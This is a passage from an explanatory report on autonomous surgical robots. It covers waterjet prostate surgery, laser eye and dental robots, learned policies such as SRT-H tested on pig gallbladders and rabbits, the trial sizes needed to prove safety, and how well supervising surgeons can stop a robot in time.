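| Cautery at the bladder neck | 546 | 1.5% | 0.7 to 3.1% |

Nobody randomised patients between these methods. Most of the men in the first row were from WATER II and had large prostates, so prostate size could explain part of the difference. But two of the cautery studies also treated large prostates, averaging 105 and 115 millilitres, and none of their 158 patients needed a transfusion. Cautery is therefore a more likely reason for the improvement than size, although surgeons had also gained experience by then.

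The bleeding, like the torn tendons in ROBODOC's hip trial, was a problem outside the cut itself. But it was easier to fix, because surgeons could see it on the day of the operation and change what they did next.

Bleeding remains the main risk. Chan and colleagues put the rate of return to the operating theatre at 4.1 per cent. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe a comparison of 75 men who had the waterjet with 75 who had laser surgery. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, fell by 2.6 grams per decilitre in the waterjet group and 0.4 in the laser group, though only one man in each group needed a transfusion. The FDA's label excludes men who can't safely stop taking blood thinners, so the good results don't apply to them.

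More serious injuries are rare but have happened. In *First Multi-Center All-Comers Study for the Aquablation Procedure*, which followed 178 men treated in ordinary practice, one man had a perforated rectum and needed a temporary colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for the bowel to empty through. *Aquablation/AquaBeam Waterjet Therapy for Benign Prostatic Hyperplasia*, a study of an Italian cohort, reports another rectal injury. Triantafyllou and colleagues cite a series of 174 men in which one complication was grade 5, meaning the patient died. These isolated cases can't establish a rate, and WATER was far too small to detect one.

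### The waterjet against the laser

For large prostates, laser enucleation is a better alternative than standard resection if the surgeon has the skill to shell out the overgrown core of the gland. It works at any size, but Berjaoui and colleagues write that surgeons need 20 to 40 cases to learn it, and cite a study in which nearly half of the centres gave it up because of its difficulty and complications.

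*WATER III* (Ritter, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compared waterjet and laser surgery in 186 men treated in Germany and Britain, who had prostates of 80 to 180 millilitres. After three months, the symptom score had fallen by 12.9 points with the waterjet and 13.1 with the laser, and the waterjet met the test for non-inferiority. Retrograde ejaculation, in which semen flows back into the bladder, affected 14.8 per cent of the waterjet group and 77.1 per cent of the laser group. None of the waterjet patients had lasting leakage of urine on exertion, compared with 9.3 per cent of the laser patients.

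WATER III randomly assigned treatment to only 66 of the 170 men whose results were analysed, although people often call it a randomised trial. All the men also knew which operation they had had. The difference in ejaculation is too large for these weaknesses to explain, but they matter more for overall complications. The estimated difference there favoured the waterjet by 9.4 percentage points, with plausible values from 31.8 points in its favour to 12.9 against.

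The 12-month results are less favourable to the machine. In UroToday's *Aquablation versus Transurethral Laser Enucleation of Large Prostates* (2026), Christian Gratzke, one of the investigators, says that symptoms improved by about 15 points in both groups, but urine flowed faster after the laser. More waterjet patients returned to theatre for bleeding, and four needed another operation because prostate tissue had been left behind.

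The waterjet leaves more tissue behind than laser surgery does. Three months after waterjet treatment, the average prostate had shrunk by 31 per cent in WATER and 41 per cent in WATER II, calculated from the volumes that Berjaoui and colleagues report. Gratzke says that an experienced surgeon removes 70 to 80 per cent with a laser. A pooled analysis by Jarai, Elmekresh and colleagues (2026), *Aquablation versus laser enucleation of the prostate for benign prostatic hyperplasia*, also found more remaining tissue and weaker urine flow after the waterjet, but no significant difference in symptoms.

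The waterjet is behind on flow and volume, but these are surrogate outcomes, and the two methods have so far done equally well on the outcome that patients notice. Patients felt no difference with the knee robots either, although those robots were not behind on their surrogate. The remaining tissue could matter later because it can keep growing. Gratzke says nobody knows whether removing more is necessary, and that results may differ after 10 or 15 years.

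Jarai and colleagues also report that, among 1,052 matched pairs of patients in American insurance claims, those who had the waterjet were almost five times as likely to return to hospital within 30 days. The excess was concentrated in the year when use of the machine grew fastest, and it disappeared when the researchers left out that year's cases. New users having trouble with bleeding could explain that pattern, but claims data can't confirm this. If that is the reason, surgeons still face a learning curve in the steps they do themselves, even though the cut is automated.

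### Lasers in the eye

Cataract surgery offers a more direct test of whether automating a step helps. The surgeon replaces the eye's clouded lens with an artificial one. She normally uses fine forceps to tear a small circular opening in the thin capsule around the clouded lens, then breaks up the lens with an ultrasound probe. A femtosecond laser, which fires extremely short pulses of light, can open the capsule and divide the lens instead. The surgeon sets the size and position of the cuts and attaches the eye to the machine with a suction ring. The machine then scans the eye and makes the cuts, stopping if the surgeon releases the pedal or the suction fails. The surgeon still removes the pieces and inserts the new lens by hand.

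The FEMCAT trial randomised 909 patients at five French university hospitals and gave the conventional group a sham laser procedure so that patients wouldn't know which method they had received. An operation counted as a success if the eye had no severe complication, saw well, and was close to the intended focus with little astigmatism. Laser operations cost more and succeeded in 41.1 per cent of eyes, compared with 43.6 per cent for conventional operations, a difference that chance could easily explain.

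FACT, a British non-inferiority trial of 785 patients at three hospitals, had much the same result. Three months after surgery, the two groups' unaided vision differed by about a tenth of a line on an eye chart. The capsule tore in two patients who had conventional surgery and in none who had laser surgery, but that is too few tears to show an advantage for the laser.

In cataract surgery, the laser makes a rounder and more consistent opening than a surgeon does, but the surgeon's is already good enough. As with the straighter knees, the machine improved a step that wasn't limiting patients' results. The case against using the laser is therefore based on its cost rather than its safety.

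Laser vision correction, which reshapes the cornea so people can do without glasses, automates more of the operation. In the sequence Gumbs and colleagues describe, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the laser, then supervises as one laser cuts a flap in the cornea and another removes tissue beneath it. No surgeon could shave a cornea that finely by hand, so the realistic alternative is to keep wearing glasses or contact lenses. Because the eyes are usually healthy, even mild side effects matter a great deal.

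Most patients see well afterwards, but side effects are common. Three months after surgery in the FDA's PROWL studies, up to 46 per cent of people who had no visual symptoms beforehand reported at least one, such as glare or haloes around lights. Up to 28 per cent of those without dry eyes before surgery developed symptoms of dryness. Fewer than 1 per cent had great difficulty with everyday activities because of their visual symptoms. In rare cases, the thinned cornea weakens and bulges. These harms can follow even when the laser removes exactly the tissue it was meant to, so greater precision alone won't prevent them, but carefully selecting patients can prevent some.

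### Drilling the jaw

A dental implant is a titanium screw that a dentist sets into the jawbone to hold an artificial tooth. The dentist plans its position on a three-dimensional scan. A tracking marker fixed to the patient's teeth or jaw lets the robot follow small head movements, which matters because the patient is usually awake. While the robot drills, the dentist watches and can stop the drill and withdraw it.

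To measure accuracy, researchers scan the jaw again and lay the result over the plan. They measure how far the top and tip of the implant are from their planned positions, and how far the implant tilts from its planned angle. In clinical studies, robots have typically placed implants within about a millimetre and three degrees of the plan. That is somewhat better than dentists usually achieve with a printed guide that fits over the teeth, and clearly better than drilling freehand. However, some figures for "robotic" implants come from arms that only steady the dentist's hand.

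Dental implant surgery is in one respect the best place to study autonomy, because the robot and the dentist can use the same drill and the same implant. In the prostate and the eye, the machine also changes the tool, replacing heat with water or forceps with a laser, which makes the effect of autonomy harder to isolate. However, studies of dental robots have concentrated on how accurately the implant is placed, and most have been too short to show whether the implants last.

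A difference in implant survival would be hard to detect. About 95 per cent of conventional implants survive for ten years. If robots raised that to 97 per cent, a trial would need about 1,500 implants in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. Greater accuracy might instead prevent injuries to the nerve that runs through the lower jaw, but dentists already plan to leave about two millimetres of bone above it, so an improvement of half a millimetre should matter mainly when there is little bone to spare.

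### What these tasks have in common

| Procedure | What the machine does alone | Accuracy | Outcome for patients | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterjet prostate surgery | Cuts tissue inside the surgeon's outline | Spares the ducts, but leaves more tissue than laser enucleation | Similar symptom relief to surgery by hand; better ejaculation | Bleeding |
| Laser-assisted cataract surgery | Opens the capsule and divides the lens | Rounder opening than by hand | Vision no better | No excess harm in FEMCAT or FACT; higher cost |
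| Laser vision correction | Cuts the flap and reshapes the cornea | Finer than any hand could manage | Most people see well without glasses | Dry eyes, glare and haloes |
| Dental implants | Drills the bone; sometimes places the implant | Within about 1 mm and 3° of the plan | Survival seldom measured | Possible nerve injury; rate not established |

Khanna and colleagues observe that AI is good at automating work in structured, predictable settings, and that most surgery is not structured or predictable. These procedures are exceptions, partly because the team can control the conditions. A suction ring holds the eye still. The waterjet's handpiece is locked to the table, and the jaw is rigid enough for a single marker to track it. The plan therefore still matches the patient when the cutting begins.

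The plan also has little time to go out of date. The waterjet cuts for four minutes and the eye lasers for less, while ROBODOC milled for about 20. The surgeon can watch the prostate on ultrasound during the cut and compare the tissue with the outline as the jet moves along it.

All four machines also cut or remove tissue rather than join it, which makes them simple to stop. If the jet fails halfway, the surgeon can finish with a heated loop. If the laser leaves the capsule partly uncut, an eye surgeon can complete the circle with forceps, and a dentist can deepen a half-drilled hole by hand. But a robot that stops halfway through joining two ends of bowel leaves a hole in it. The bowel also moves whenever the needle touches it.

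A task with these features is suitable for a machine but may not be worth automating. Laser cataract surgery has all of them, and patients gained nothing measurable. The waterjet did better because standard resection had a drawback, the loss of ejaculation, and because the best alternative for large glands depends on a skill that many surgeons never acquire.

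## How well do robots that learn to operate perform?

Bowel, liver and blood vessels, unlike bone, don't keep the shape they had on the scan. They shift with every breath and stretch when an instrument pulls on them, so a path calculated before the operation may be wrong by the time the robot starts to cut. They also bleed, and a little blood can cover the structure the camera has to show. Fat and connective tissue hide much of the anatomy from the start. In a gall-bladder removal, the surgeon has to dissect for some time before she can see the ducts she must tell apart.

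A robot operating on soft tissue therefore has to keep revising its movements during the operation. Engineers first tried to write the rules for this themselves, and more recently they have trained programs on recordings of people operating.

### Planned stitches in live pigs

The best-known robot of the older kind is the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, which sewed together cut ends of bowel in live pigs. In Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), Axel Krieger, a roboticist at Johns Hopkins University, says his group's study of STAR dates from 2022.

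According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, STAR depended on a special endoscope that combined three-dimensional imaging with a near-infrared camera, which tracked markers on the tissue. Software planned the stitches on the measured surface, and hand-written rules governed the sequence of actions. STAR was therefore closer to a robot that executes a plan than to one that runs a learned policy, although it had to fit its plan to moving tissue.

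*Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a 2026 review, reports that early demonstrations of this kind matched or beat experts on precision and consistency. Those are surrogate outcomes for what a patient needs, which is a join that doesn't leak. The approach is also hard to extend, because engineers have to write new rules for each new task.

### How SRT-H chooses its movements

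Krieger's group then turned to imitation learning, in which a program learns to reproduce recorded demonstrations. The Independent reported that the group's first such system handled a needle, lifted tissue and sewed, but that each task took only a few seconds. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to a whole stage of gall-bladder removal. The robot is a research version of the da Vinci that uses ordinary colour cameras and works without markers on the tissue.

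SRT-H uses two transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots. One chooses what to do next and the other produces the movement. They work in a loop:

1. Every three seconds, the high-level model processes the five latest images from the endoscope.
2. It produces an instruction for the next task, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. It also produces a corrective instruction, such as moving the right arm to the right, and a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs correcting.
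3. If the flag is yes, the software passes on the corrective instruction. Otherwise it passes on the task.
4. The low-level policy combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and from two small cameras on the instruments, and generates about two seconds of movement.
5. The robot carries out a short burst of movement, and the process repeats with new images.

A supervisor can read the instructions and override them by voice or touchscreen. This is a practical advantage over a single network that turns images directly into movement. But the supervisor can't tell from an instruction to clip the left tube what in the image led the model to choose that tube.

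The robot learned to make corrections from demonstrations in which people sometimes put the instruments in a bad position on purpose, for instance by missing a grasp, and then showed how to recover, according to the project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025). Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026) published the recordings in *ImitateCholec*, including about 13,200 ordinary demonstrations and 5,200 recoveries. Krieger told Science Friday that the work involves anticipating how the robot might fail and adding those failures to the training data. The robot may therefore cope less well with mistakes that nobody anticipated.

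Recovery matters because errors accumulate. If each of 17 tasks succeeded 99 times in 100, independently of the others, the robot would complete the whole sequence only 84 per cent of the time. Completing it 99 per cent of the time would require a success rate of 99.94 per cent on each task. A robot that can detect a missed grasp and try again doesn't need such a high success rate on the first attempt.

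The 18,000 training demonstrations are less varied than their number suggests, because they came from only 34 pig gallbladders, or about 540 from each. The team used clips that would not lock and closed the scissors only partway until the last repetition, so that it could reuse each organ that often. According to Hansen and colleagues, two research assistants without a clinical role recorded the demonstrations after a surgical resident trained them, and one of the two recorded 94 per cent. Press accounts, however, say that the robot learned from surgeons, and Krieger spoke of expert surgeons.

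### Eight gallbladders

The test covered the stage in which a surgeon closes off and cuts the small duct and the artery that lead to the gallbladder. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, puts three clips on one tube and cuts between them, then does the same to the other tube. It returns to its starting position after each clip or cut, which brings the total to 17 tasks.

Kim and colleagues ran SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders not used in its training, and it completed all 17 tasks on every one without a human correcting it. It corrected itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans*. In one video, the clip applier closes in on both tubes, and the high-level model redirects it to one. The Independent reported that the robot also succeeded when the researchers changed its starting position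 or added a blood-like dye.

The high-level model was 97 per cent accurate in predicting the next task and 95 per cent accurate in detecting when a correction was needed, but only 70 per cent accurate in choosing which correction to make. The robot probably succeeded anyway because a poor correction lasts only until the next update, three seconds later. An update can reposition a misplaced clip applier, but it could not undo a cut to the wrong duct.

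SRT-H was nearly 41 per cent slower than an expert surgeon, though its movements were shorter and smoother. Both findings are weak evidence because the team compared the robot with only one surgeon. Krieger also told Science Friday that they ran it slowly so that they could intervene.

The conditions were also much easier than those in a patient. Before the robot started, people had dissected the tissue until both tubes were clearly visible. During data collection, a third robotic arm held the organ still, the camera stayed in one position and a clamp kept bile from leaking out. People reloaded the clips and changed the instruments. The organs came from dead animals, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. The cameras on the instruments were too bulky for the ports used in keyhole surgery.

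Hansen and colleagues also excluded about 10 per cent of organs from their dataset because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that branched or crossed the duct. The eight test organs probably had no such anatomy either, because the sequence of 17 tasks assumes two separate tubes. Reuters, in a report carried by Medical Brief's *AI surgical robot performs gallbladder op autonomously* (2025), said that the organs varied widely in appearance and anatomy, but they could have done so and still had two separable tubes.

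Dissection matters a great deal for safety, because surgeons rely on it to tell the main bile duct from the small one. In SRT-H's test, humans had already done the dissection. The result is good evidence that a learned policy can clip and cut tubes that someone has exposed, but provides hardly any evidence about whether the policy would avoid injuring the main duct.

Some of the publicity overstated the experiment. ZME Science quotes Krieger as calling it "really a full procedure", but he told Science Friday that gall-bladder surgery has three large parts and that the robot did the second.

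### Four live rabbits

Yee and colleagues, of Seoul National University and the company Rosota, reported in September 2026 that a robot running a learned policy had removed the appendix from live rabbits. Most keyhole surgery leaves no record of how the surgeon's hands moved, so the researchers clipped small motion sensors to ordinary hand-held instruments. A surgeon operated on four rabbits while the sensors recorded each instrument's angle, depth and jaw opening. After discarding faulty recordings, the researchers had 849 demonstrations, totalling 135 minutes of surgery.

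Nearly all of the 849 demonstrations were rehearsals. On each animal, the surgeon went through the motions several times with the electric cutter's current off and cut the appendix only in the last recording. So at most four demonstrations can show live tissue being cut with the current on.

The policy is a diffusion model, which starts with random movements and refines them over several passes into a sequence that resembles the demonstrations. It uses only the last fifth of a second of images and instrument positions, which is too little to tell how far the operation has progressed. A second program was therefore supposed to identify the current phase from the video: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching with the cutter, or cutting.

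In the live animals, that program's choice of phase matched the surgeon's only 24.6 per cent of the time, no better than choosing among the four phases at random, so the surgeon had to set the phase by pressing a key. This is *shared autonomy*, in which the machine performs the movements while a human makes some of the decisions, in this case when to start the next step. The surgeon also placed the instruments in the animal before handing over control, and could take it back at any time.

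Three of the four operations succeeded. In those three, the policy controlled the instruments from the first approach to the cut, for 34, 17 and 15 seconds, without the surgeon touching them. In the fourth rabbit, one robotic arm started near the limit of its joints. A safety program stopped the arm before the policy could act, and the team finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation without visible complications.

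Yee and colleagues attribute the fourth result to the controller rather than the policy. That distinction helps engineers, but a patient would have had a conversion whichever was responsible, so three in four is the fairer count.

They believe that no learned policy had fired an electric cutter in a live animal before. Five conditions had to hold before the current could flow:

- the policy's signal for the cutter was above a set threshold;
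- the policy had requested the current twice in a row;
- the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed;
- the system was armed;
- a safety switch under the operator's control allowed it.

The policy met these conditions for 10.8 seconds in total, and the jaws were closed throughout. The conditions guard against a stray signal and against an open instrument sparking against nearby tissue. They don't test what is between the jaws, which only the people watching could judge.

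### Other robots that learn, and the shortage of examples

Few learned policies have been tested in live animals so far. Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong trained policies in simulation, using reinforcement learning, and then tried them in a live animal. Yee and colleagues list three tasks, all done without an electric cutter: holding tissue aside, picking up gauze and placing clips. The university's *The Surgeon's Third Hand* (2025) calls this the first validation of "multifunctional surgical automation" in a live animal. STAR had already stitched bowel in live pigs, so the claim to be first depends on the word "multifunctional".

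Several groups have trained robots to assist surgeons. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, trained a robot arm to follow a surgeon's sewing, grab the thread, pull it through and let go. They collected 160 demonstrations and tested four types of policy. The best-known result is a 92 per cent stitch completion rate, from a trial in which a surgeon and the robot sewed together. Roughly one stitch in 12 failed, which is tolerable when a surgeon is holding the needle and can pull the thread herself, but would be unacceptable in a robot closing a bowel alone.

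How researchers define success also affects such figures. For *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026), which included 15 trials on pig bowel removed from the body, two medical students and a surgical resident labelled each attempt a success or a failure from its last frame. A grasp that bruised the bowel could still count as a success if the last frame looked good. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (September 2026) has a stronger design in one respect, because the same surgeon operated on artificial organs with the robot and with human assistants at three levels of experience, so differences between surgeons could not distort the comparison.

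All these projects need demonstrations, and *SurgVIL* (2026) identifies collecting them as a central bottleneck. It proposes learning from surgical videos that are already public instead. However, Yee and colleagues put the error in instrument positions estimated from such videos at 6 to 12 millimetres. In their simulations, a depth error of 2.7 millimetres was enough to make the robot usually fail to lift the appendix.

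There appears to be no published case of a learned policy cutting a human patient. In July 2025 Krieger said that his group would next test on live pigs, and would design a first human study only if that went well. As an example of autonomy in hospitals, he cited an FDA-cleared camera that follows the operation by itself but doesn't move any surgical tools.

### What eight out of eight can establish

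SRT-H succeeded in all eight attempts, but a test this small leaves its true success rate uncertain. The result is compatible with any rate from 63 to 100 per cent, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval. A system with a true success rate of 63 per cent would have a 2.5 per cent chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.63⁸ ≈ 0.025), which is the cut-off for the lower end of the interval.

Three successes in four rabbits give a confidence interval of 19 to 99 per cent for the success rate. Excluding the fourth rabbit, on the grounds that the policy never had control, raises the lower end only to 29 per cent.

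SRT-H completed 17 tasks on each of eight organs, but the sample size is eight, because tasks on the same organ are not independent. A gallbladder with clear, well-separated tubes makes all 17 easier. Counting the results as 136 independent successes would wrongly put the lower limit on the success rate at 97 per cent. *EndoRSI* (2026), a study of a robot that steers an endoscope through pig windpipes, handles this properly. For one part of the study, with 147 attempts on three windpipes, it treats only the windpipes as independent and repeated attempts in the same windpipe as technical repetitions.

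The intervals are also valid only if the organs tested are a random sample of those the robot would later operate on. If the team left out difficult anatomy, the true rate in ordinary patients could be below the interval.

### How many operations a safety claim needs

Showing that a robot causes fewer serious injuries than ordinary surgery takes far more patients than measuring whether it can complete the operation, because such injuries are already rare.

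If a robot's true injury rate is *p* and its operations are independent, the chance that it completes *n* operations without an injury is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. At any higher injury rate, a record with no injuries would have less than a 5 per cent chance. After 100 operations without an injury, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent.

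Suppose surgeons injure the bile duct in 0.3 per cent of gall-bladder removals, a round figure a little above the 0.2 per cent of older Americans who needed the duct reconstructed after laparoscopic surgery. The robot would have to complete 1,000 operations without an injury to rule out a higher rate, or 1,500 if the standard were 0.2 per cent.

Even a robot twice as safe as surgeons, with a true injury rate of 0.15 per cent, would have only a 22 per cent chance of passing this test by completing 1,000 operations without an injury. If one injury occurred, the researchers would need about 1,600 operations in total to rule out the surgeons' rate of 0.3 per cent.

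Showing that the robot is safer than surgeons requires a comparison. The usual formula for the number of patients in each group is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two injury rates. The figure 7.85 reflects two conventional choices: an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5 per cent chance of finding one, in either direction, when none exists. With rates of 0.3 and 0.15 per cent, the formula gives about 15,700 patients per group. The researchers would expect about 47 injuries in one group and 24 in the other.

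| Claim about the robot, if surgeons injure 0.3% | Operations needed |
|---|---|
| Its injury rate is below 0.3% | 1,000 by the robot, with no injuries |
| The same, after one injury | About 1,600 by the robot |
| Its rate is less than 0.3 points above the surgeons' rate | About 5,200 in each group, if the true rates are equal |
| It halves the injury rate | About 15,700 in each group |

The last trial would need 31,400 patients, about 25 times as many as REAL, the trial of robotic surgery for rectal cancer. Americans have at least 700,000 gall-bladder removals a year, so about two weeks' worth would be enough. The obstacle is that thousands of people would have to let a robot operate on them before anyone knew whether it was as safe as a surgeon.

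These numbers are minimums. They are sufficient only if nobody drops out, the hospitals detect every injury, including those that appear months later, and one operation's result does not help predict the next. That last condition is especially doubtful for software. Other surgeons might not repeat one surgeon's misjudgment, but every copy of a policy has the same weaknesses. If it misreads a particular variation in the duct, it may injure nearly every patient who has that variation, in every hospital. A trial with few such patients could miss the problem.

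Retraining also makes safety harder to establish, because it changes the policy that the trial tested. A thousand safe operations with last year's version are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence about this year's version than the same record with the new version would be.

### What simulation and early trials can find

A simulator can run an operation thousands of times without hurting anyone. If 10,000 simulated operations produce no injuries, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the injury rate in the simulator, but not on the rate in patients.

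The rabbit study shows both the uses and the limits of simulation. Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs of their policy on a simulated rabbit abdomen, running each 16 times, before trying the best one on real tissue. The simulator was valuable because a common test, how closely a policy's predicted movements match recordings kept out of the training data, would have misled them. As they let more of the image-processing network adapt to their recordings, the match improved, but the share of runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry port rose from 6 to 69 per cent.

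One of the models with the lowest rates of dangerous movement in the simulator, a large one pre-trained on medical robotics data, never closed the instrument's jaws on the appendix. A robot that did nothing would also score well on this measure, so a safety figure for an autonomous robot means little without its completion rate.

The simulator did not predict actual rates well. The chosen design strained against the port in 19 per cent of simulated runs, but never in 15 sessions on a rabbit cadaver or in the live animals. The simulator overestimated the risk here, but it might underestimate it next time, because the researchers used nominal values for tissue stiffness and the simulator could score a run only until the jaws closed, so it could not test the cut or what happens when a vessel bleeds.

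Newer simulators learn from video instead of calculating the forces on tissue. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) describes one for testing policies on tasks that include clipping and cutting in gall-bladder surgery. The generated scene sometimes breaks the laws of physics, and if that affects the result, the evaluators count the run as a failure. This is sensible, but it means some failures result from simulator errors rather than from the policy.

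Testing in stages, from organs outside the body to live animals and then a few patients, is a good way to find common faults. In the cadaver sessions, the phase-identifying program jumped to the final phase after about ten seconds, so the surgeon took over that job before the live operations. But success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. Yee and colleagues concluded that a policy for operating on live tissue has to be trained on data from live tissue, because training first on cadaver recordings had helped only when live recordings were scarce.

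Rare faults can go undetected through every early stage of testing. In a first trial with 20 patients, a fault that affects one operation in ten has an 88 per cent chance of appearing at least once, but an injury that affects three in 1,000 has only a 6 per cent chance. A supervising surgeon may also stop the robot before it does harm, so the number of injuries reflects the performance of both. To assess the robot alone, the trial would have to record every intervention and the surgeon's reason for it.

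## Does a supervising surgeon make an autonomous robot safe?

Every hospital robot that executes a plan has a supervising surgeon or dentist who has approved the plan and can stop the machine. Researchers testing learned policies also keep a person in this role. But a stop button protects the patient only if the supervisor notices the error in time, knows what it means and can finish the operation without the robot.

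### The supervisor's job, step by step

Suppose a robot is removing a gall bladder and is about to clip the main bile duct instead of the small one. To prevent the injury, the supervising surgeon has to:

1. notice that something is wrong, for instance that the clip applier is lower than expected;
2. understand the error, by recognising the tube as the main duct;
3. decide whether to stop the robot, redirect it or let it carry on;
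4. stop it before the clip closes;
5. repair any damage and finish the operation by hand.

The second step is the weak one in this example, because a supervisor looking at the same picture could make the same mistake as the robot.

The third step is harder when the robot can correct itself. SRT-H, the robot tested on pig gallbladders, corrected itself about six times per operation, so a supervisor who stopped it at every wrong movement would interrupt it often. If the supervisor instead waited for it to recover, they would sometimes step in too late.

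The more often the robot would injure the duct on its own, the larger the share of injuries the supervisor has to prevent. If an unsupervised robot would injure the duct in 1 per cent of operations, the supervisor would have to prevent 80 per cent of those injuries to bring the rate down to the 0.2 per cent that surgeons achieve with hand-held instruments. If the robot would injure 5 per cent, the supervisor would have to prevent 96 per cent.

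### How far a tool travels before someone stops it

The distance a tool travels after something goes wrong is its speed multiplied by the time it takes to stop:

distance = speed × (person's reaction time + machine's stopping time)

In an experiment at a hospital in Leipzig, medical students and newly qualified doctors had to press a foot pedal whenever they heard a sound. They took about 0.6 seconds to react when they had nothing else to do and 1.1 seconds while drilling bone in an artificial skull. The best figure available here for a distracted person's reaction time comes from driving. Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* that people who had been typing on a phone took an average of 2.7 seconds to take over a simulated car when they avoided a collision, and slightly longer when they didn't.

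The table assumes that the robot needs another tenth of a second to stop. The speeds are illustrative.

| Who or what stops the tool | Total time | At 1 mm/s | At 5 mm/s | At 20 mm/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | 0.1 s | 0.1 mm | 0.5 mm | 2 mm |
| Person waiting for an alarm | 0.7 s | 0.7 mm | 3.5 mm | 14 mm |
| Person busy with another task | 1.2 s | 1.2 mm | 6 mm | 24 mm |
| Distracted person | 2.8 s | 2.8 mm | 14 mm | 56 mm |

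A tool moving at 5 millimetres per second reaches a blood vessel 3 millimetres away in 0.6 seconds, and only the automatic stop is fast enough to prevent the injury. At 1 millimetre per second, everyone in the table could prevent it, although the distracted person would stop the tool just 0.2 millimetres from the vessel.

These figures are optimistic because the reaction times are measured from an alarm. Without one, a surgeon first has to recognise from the video that a movement is wrong. The times are also averages, so many reactions would be slower.

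The simplest remedy is to slow the robot down. A busy supervisor who needs 1.2 seconds to react can protect a vessel 3 millimetres away if the tool moves no faster than 2.5 millimetres per second. The SRT-H robot ran slowly for this reason, but operating slowly on a patient means more time under anaesthetic.

It is better to make the robot wait for the surgeon's approval before an irreversible step. Surgeons using ROBODOC had to confirm each step before the robot took it. If a gall-bladder robot paused after placing its clips and cut only when the surgeon agreed, she could take as long as she needed to check the anatomy. She might still approve out of habit after a hundred uneventful operations, and a pause wouldn't prevent a slip between steps.

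### What experiments have found

Hardly anyone seems to have tested how well surgeons supervise a robot that operates by itself. The closest surgical experiments involve a drill that the surgeon holds. Before the operation, someone marks the dangerous structures on a scan. During the operation, a computer tracks the drill and switches it off when it reaches the edge of the permitted zone.

In the Leipzig experiment, 14 participants removed bone from behind the ear of the artificial skull, once with this system and once without. Three of them injured a large vein that drains the brain when working without the system, and none did when working with it. Three injuries are too few to show that the system prevents them, because even if it made no difference, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three happened without it.

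However, the operation took longer with the system (100 minutes, against 64 without it), and participants rated their frustration higher (15.0 out of 20, against 6.4). This was mainly because the drill often stopped when nothing was wrong, for instance when the camera had lost sight of it. Participants then had to look up from the microscope to find out why. With the system, they also answered fewer questions about the patient's anatomy correctly (1.0 out of 3, against 1.64), possibly because they paid less attention to what the system was guarding. They did no worse on the other three measures of how well they understood the situation.

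Seven experienced surgeons later tried the same kind of system. The quality of their work improved and their bodies showed less strain, but they were slower and felt they were working harder, so these drawbacks aren't limited to beginners.

Levendovics and colleagues tested the handover by turning a da Vinci console into a car simulator and recruiting 15 licensed drivers. The car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds while the driver typed a message on a phone outside the console. An alarm then sounded three seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian, who in half the scenarios was safely on the pavement. Drivers crashed fairly often, mostly into the kerb, and collisions were more frequent in the second scenario, when another car was approaching and the alarm was false. Someone who takes over suddenly can therefore cause an accident that the machine would not have had.

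The drivers' takeover speed had no detectable relation to whether they crashed. Their understanding of the situation was strongly related to whether they crashed in the last two scenarios, but across all four the relation was weak and could be due to chance. The experiment had no comparison group of drivers who kept their eyes on the road, and a surgeon watching a screen should do better than a driver writing a text. Still, the result suggests that keeping the supervisor's eyes in the right place is not enough. The da Vinci console's sensor detects whether the surgeon's head is in position, but a sensor of that kind can't measure whether she understands what she sees.

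Experiments with robotic assistants are more encouraging. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025), a review, lists user studies in which automation reduced the surgeon's workload or saved time. In one study of ten participants, automatic navigation cut task time by about a quarter. *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery* describes an assistant that clears blood from the view. With it, people finished faster and found the work less demanding than when they steered the suction tool themselves.

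But these assistants take over a side task while the surgeon keeps operating, so she has good reason to stay alert. A robot that does the main task gives her less to do. Levendovics and colleagues cite research showing that people are bad at watching passively for long periods and tend to trust automation too much.

The rest of the team can partly make up for a supervising surgeon's inattention. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* describes how surgeons at the console of a surgeon-controlled robot can become so immersed that they lose track of the room, and how colleagues at the bedside can help by watching the patient and the robot's arms. But those colleagues may also disengage when the robot leaves them with less to do, so a hospital can't assume they will be attentive when the surgeon isn't.

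### When the machine's picture is wrong

Supervisors can also fail because they believe what the machine shows them. In a survey, 213 German surgeons were asked about image-guided navigation, which displays an instrument's position on the patient's scan. Most trusted the technology, and about one in five showed signs of relying on it too much.

An error about an instrument's position could be especially dangerous in sinus surgery, because the surgeon works close to the brain and the carotid arteries that supply it. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) examined reports about the TruDi Navigation System. Acclarent announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system, which had been on the market for about three years. Up to then, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received at least 100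 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of those injuries allegedly occurred after the system showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after injuries to a major artery.

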